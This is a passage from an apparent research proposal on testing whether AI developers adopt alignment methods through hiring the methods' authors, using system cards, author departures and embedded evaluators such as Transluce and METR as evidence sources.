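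As with the patents, the study should check whether use of the two groups of methods was already diverging before the hire. It should also follow authors who leave. If a practice disappears from a developer's documents after its author goes, while recipes remain, that would support the prediction that she was its main user. Departures for family reasons, or because a whole office closed, would be better evidence than others, because an author may quit after the company has lost interest in her work.

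Developers may write longer system cards over time, but this would raise documented use in both groups and largely cancel out. A recruit who helps to write the card may mention her own method, just as inventors cite their own patents, so readers of the cards should count a method only if the developer reports a result from it or describes how it used the method. The test could also understate what a recruit brought, because she may help her colleagues understand other outsiders' papers, which would raise use of the controls too.

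System cards would show tests more reliably than training methods, at least for developers that keep their training secret. They would also miss methods used only on internal models. Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused, though it can't publish results on internal-only models. METR has wider freedom to publish at Anthropic. Without revealing any model's architecture, it could record once a year which alignment methods the company's staff use, when they began using each one, and whether the method's author is among the people running it.
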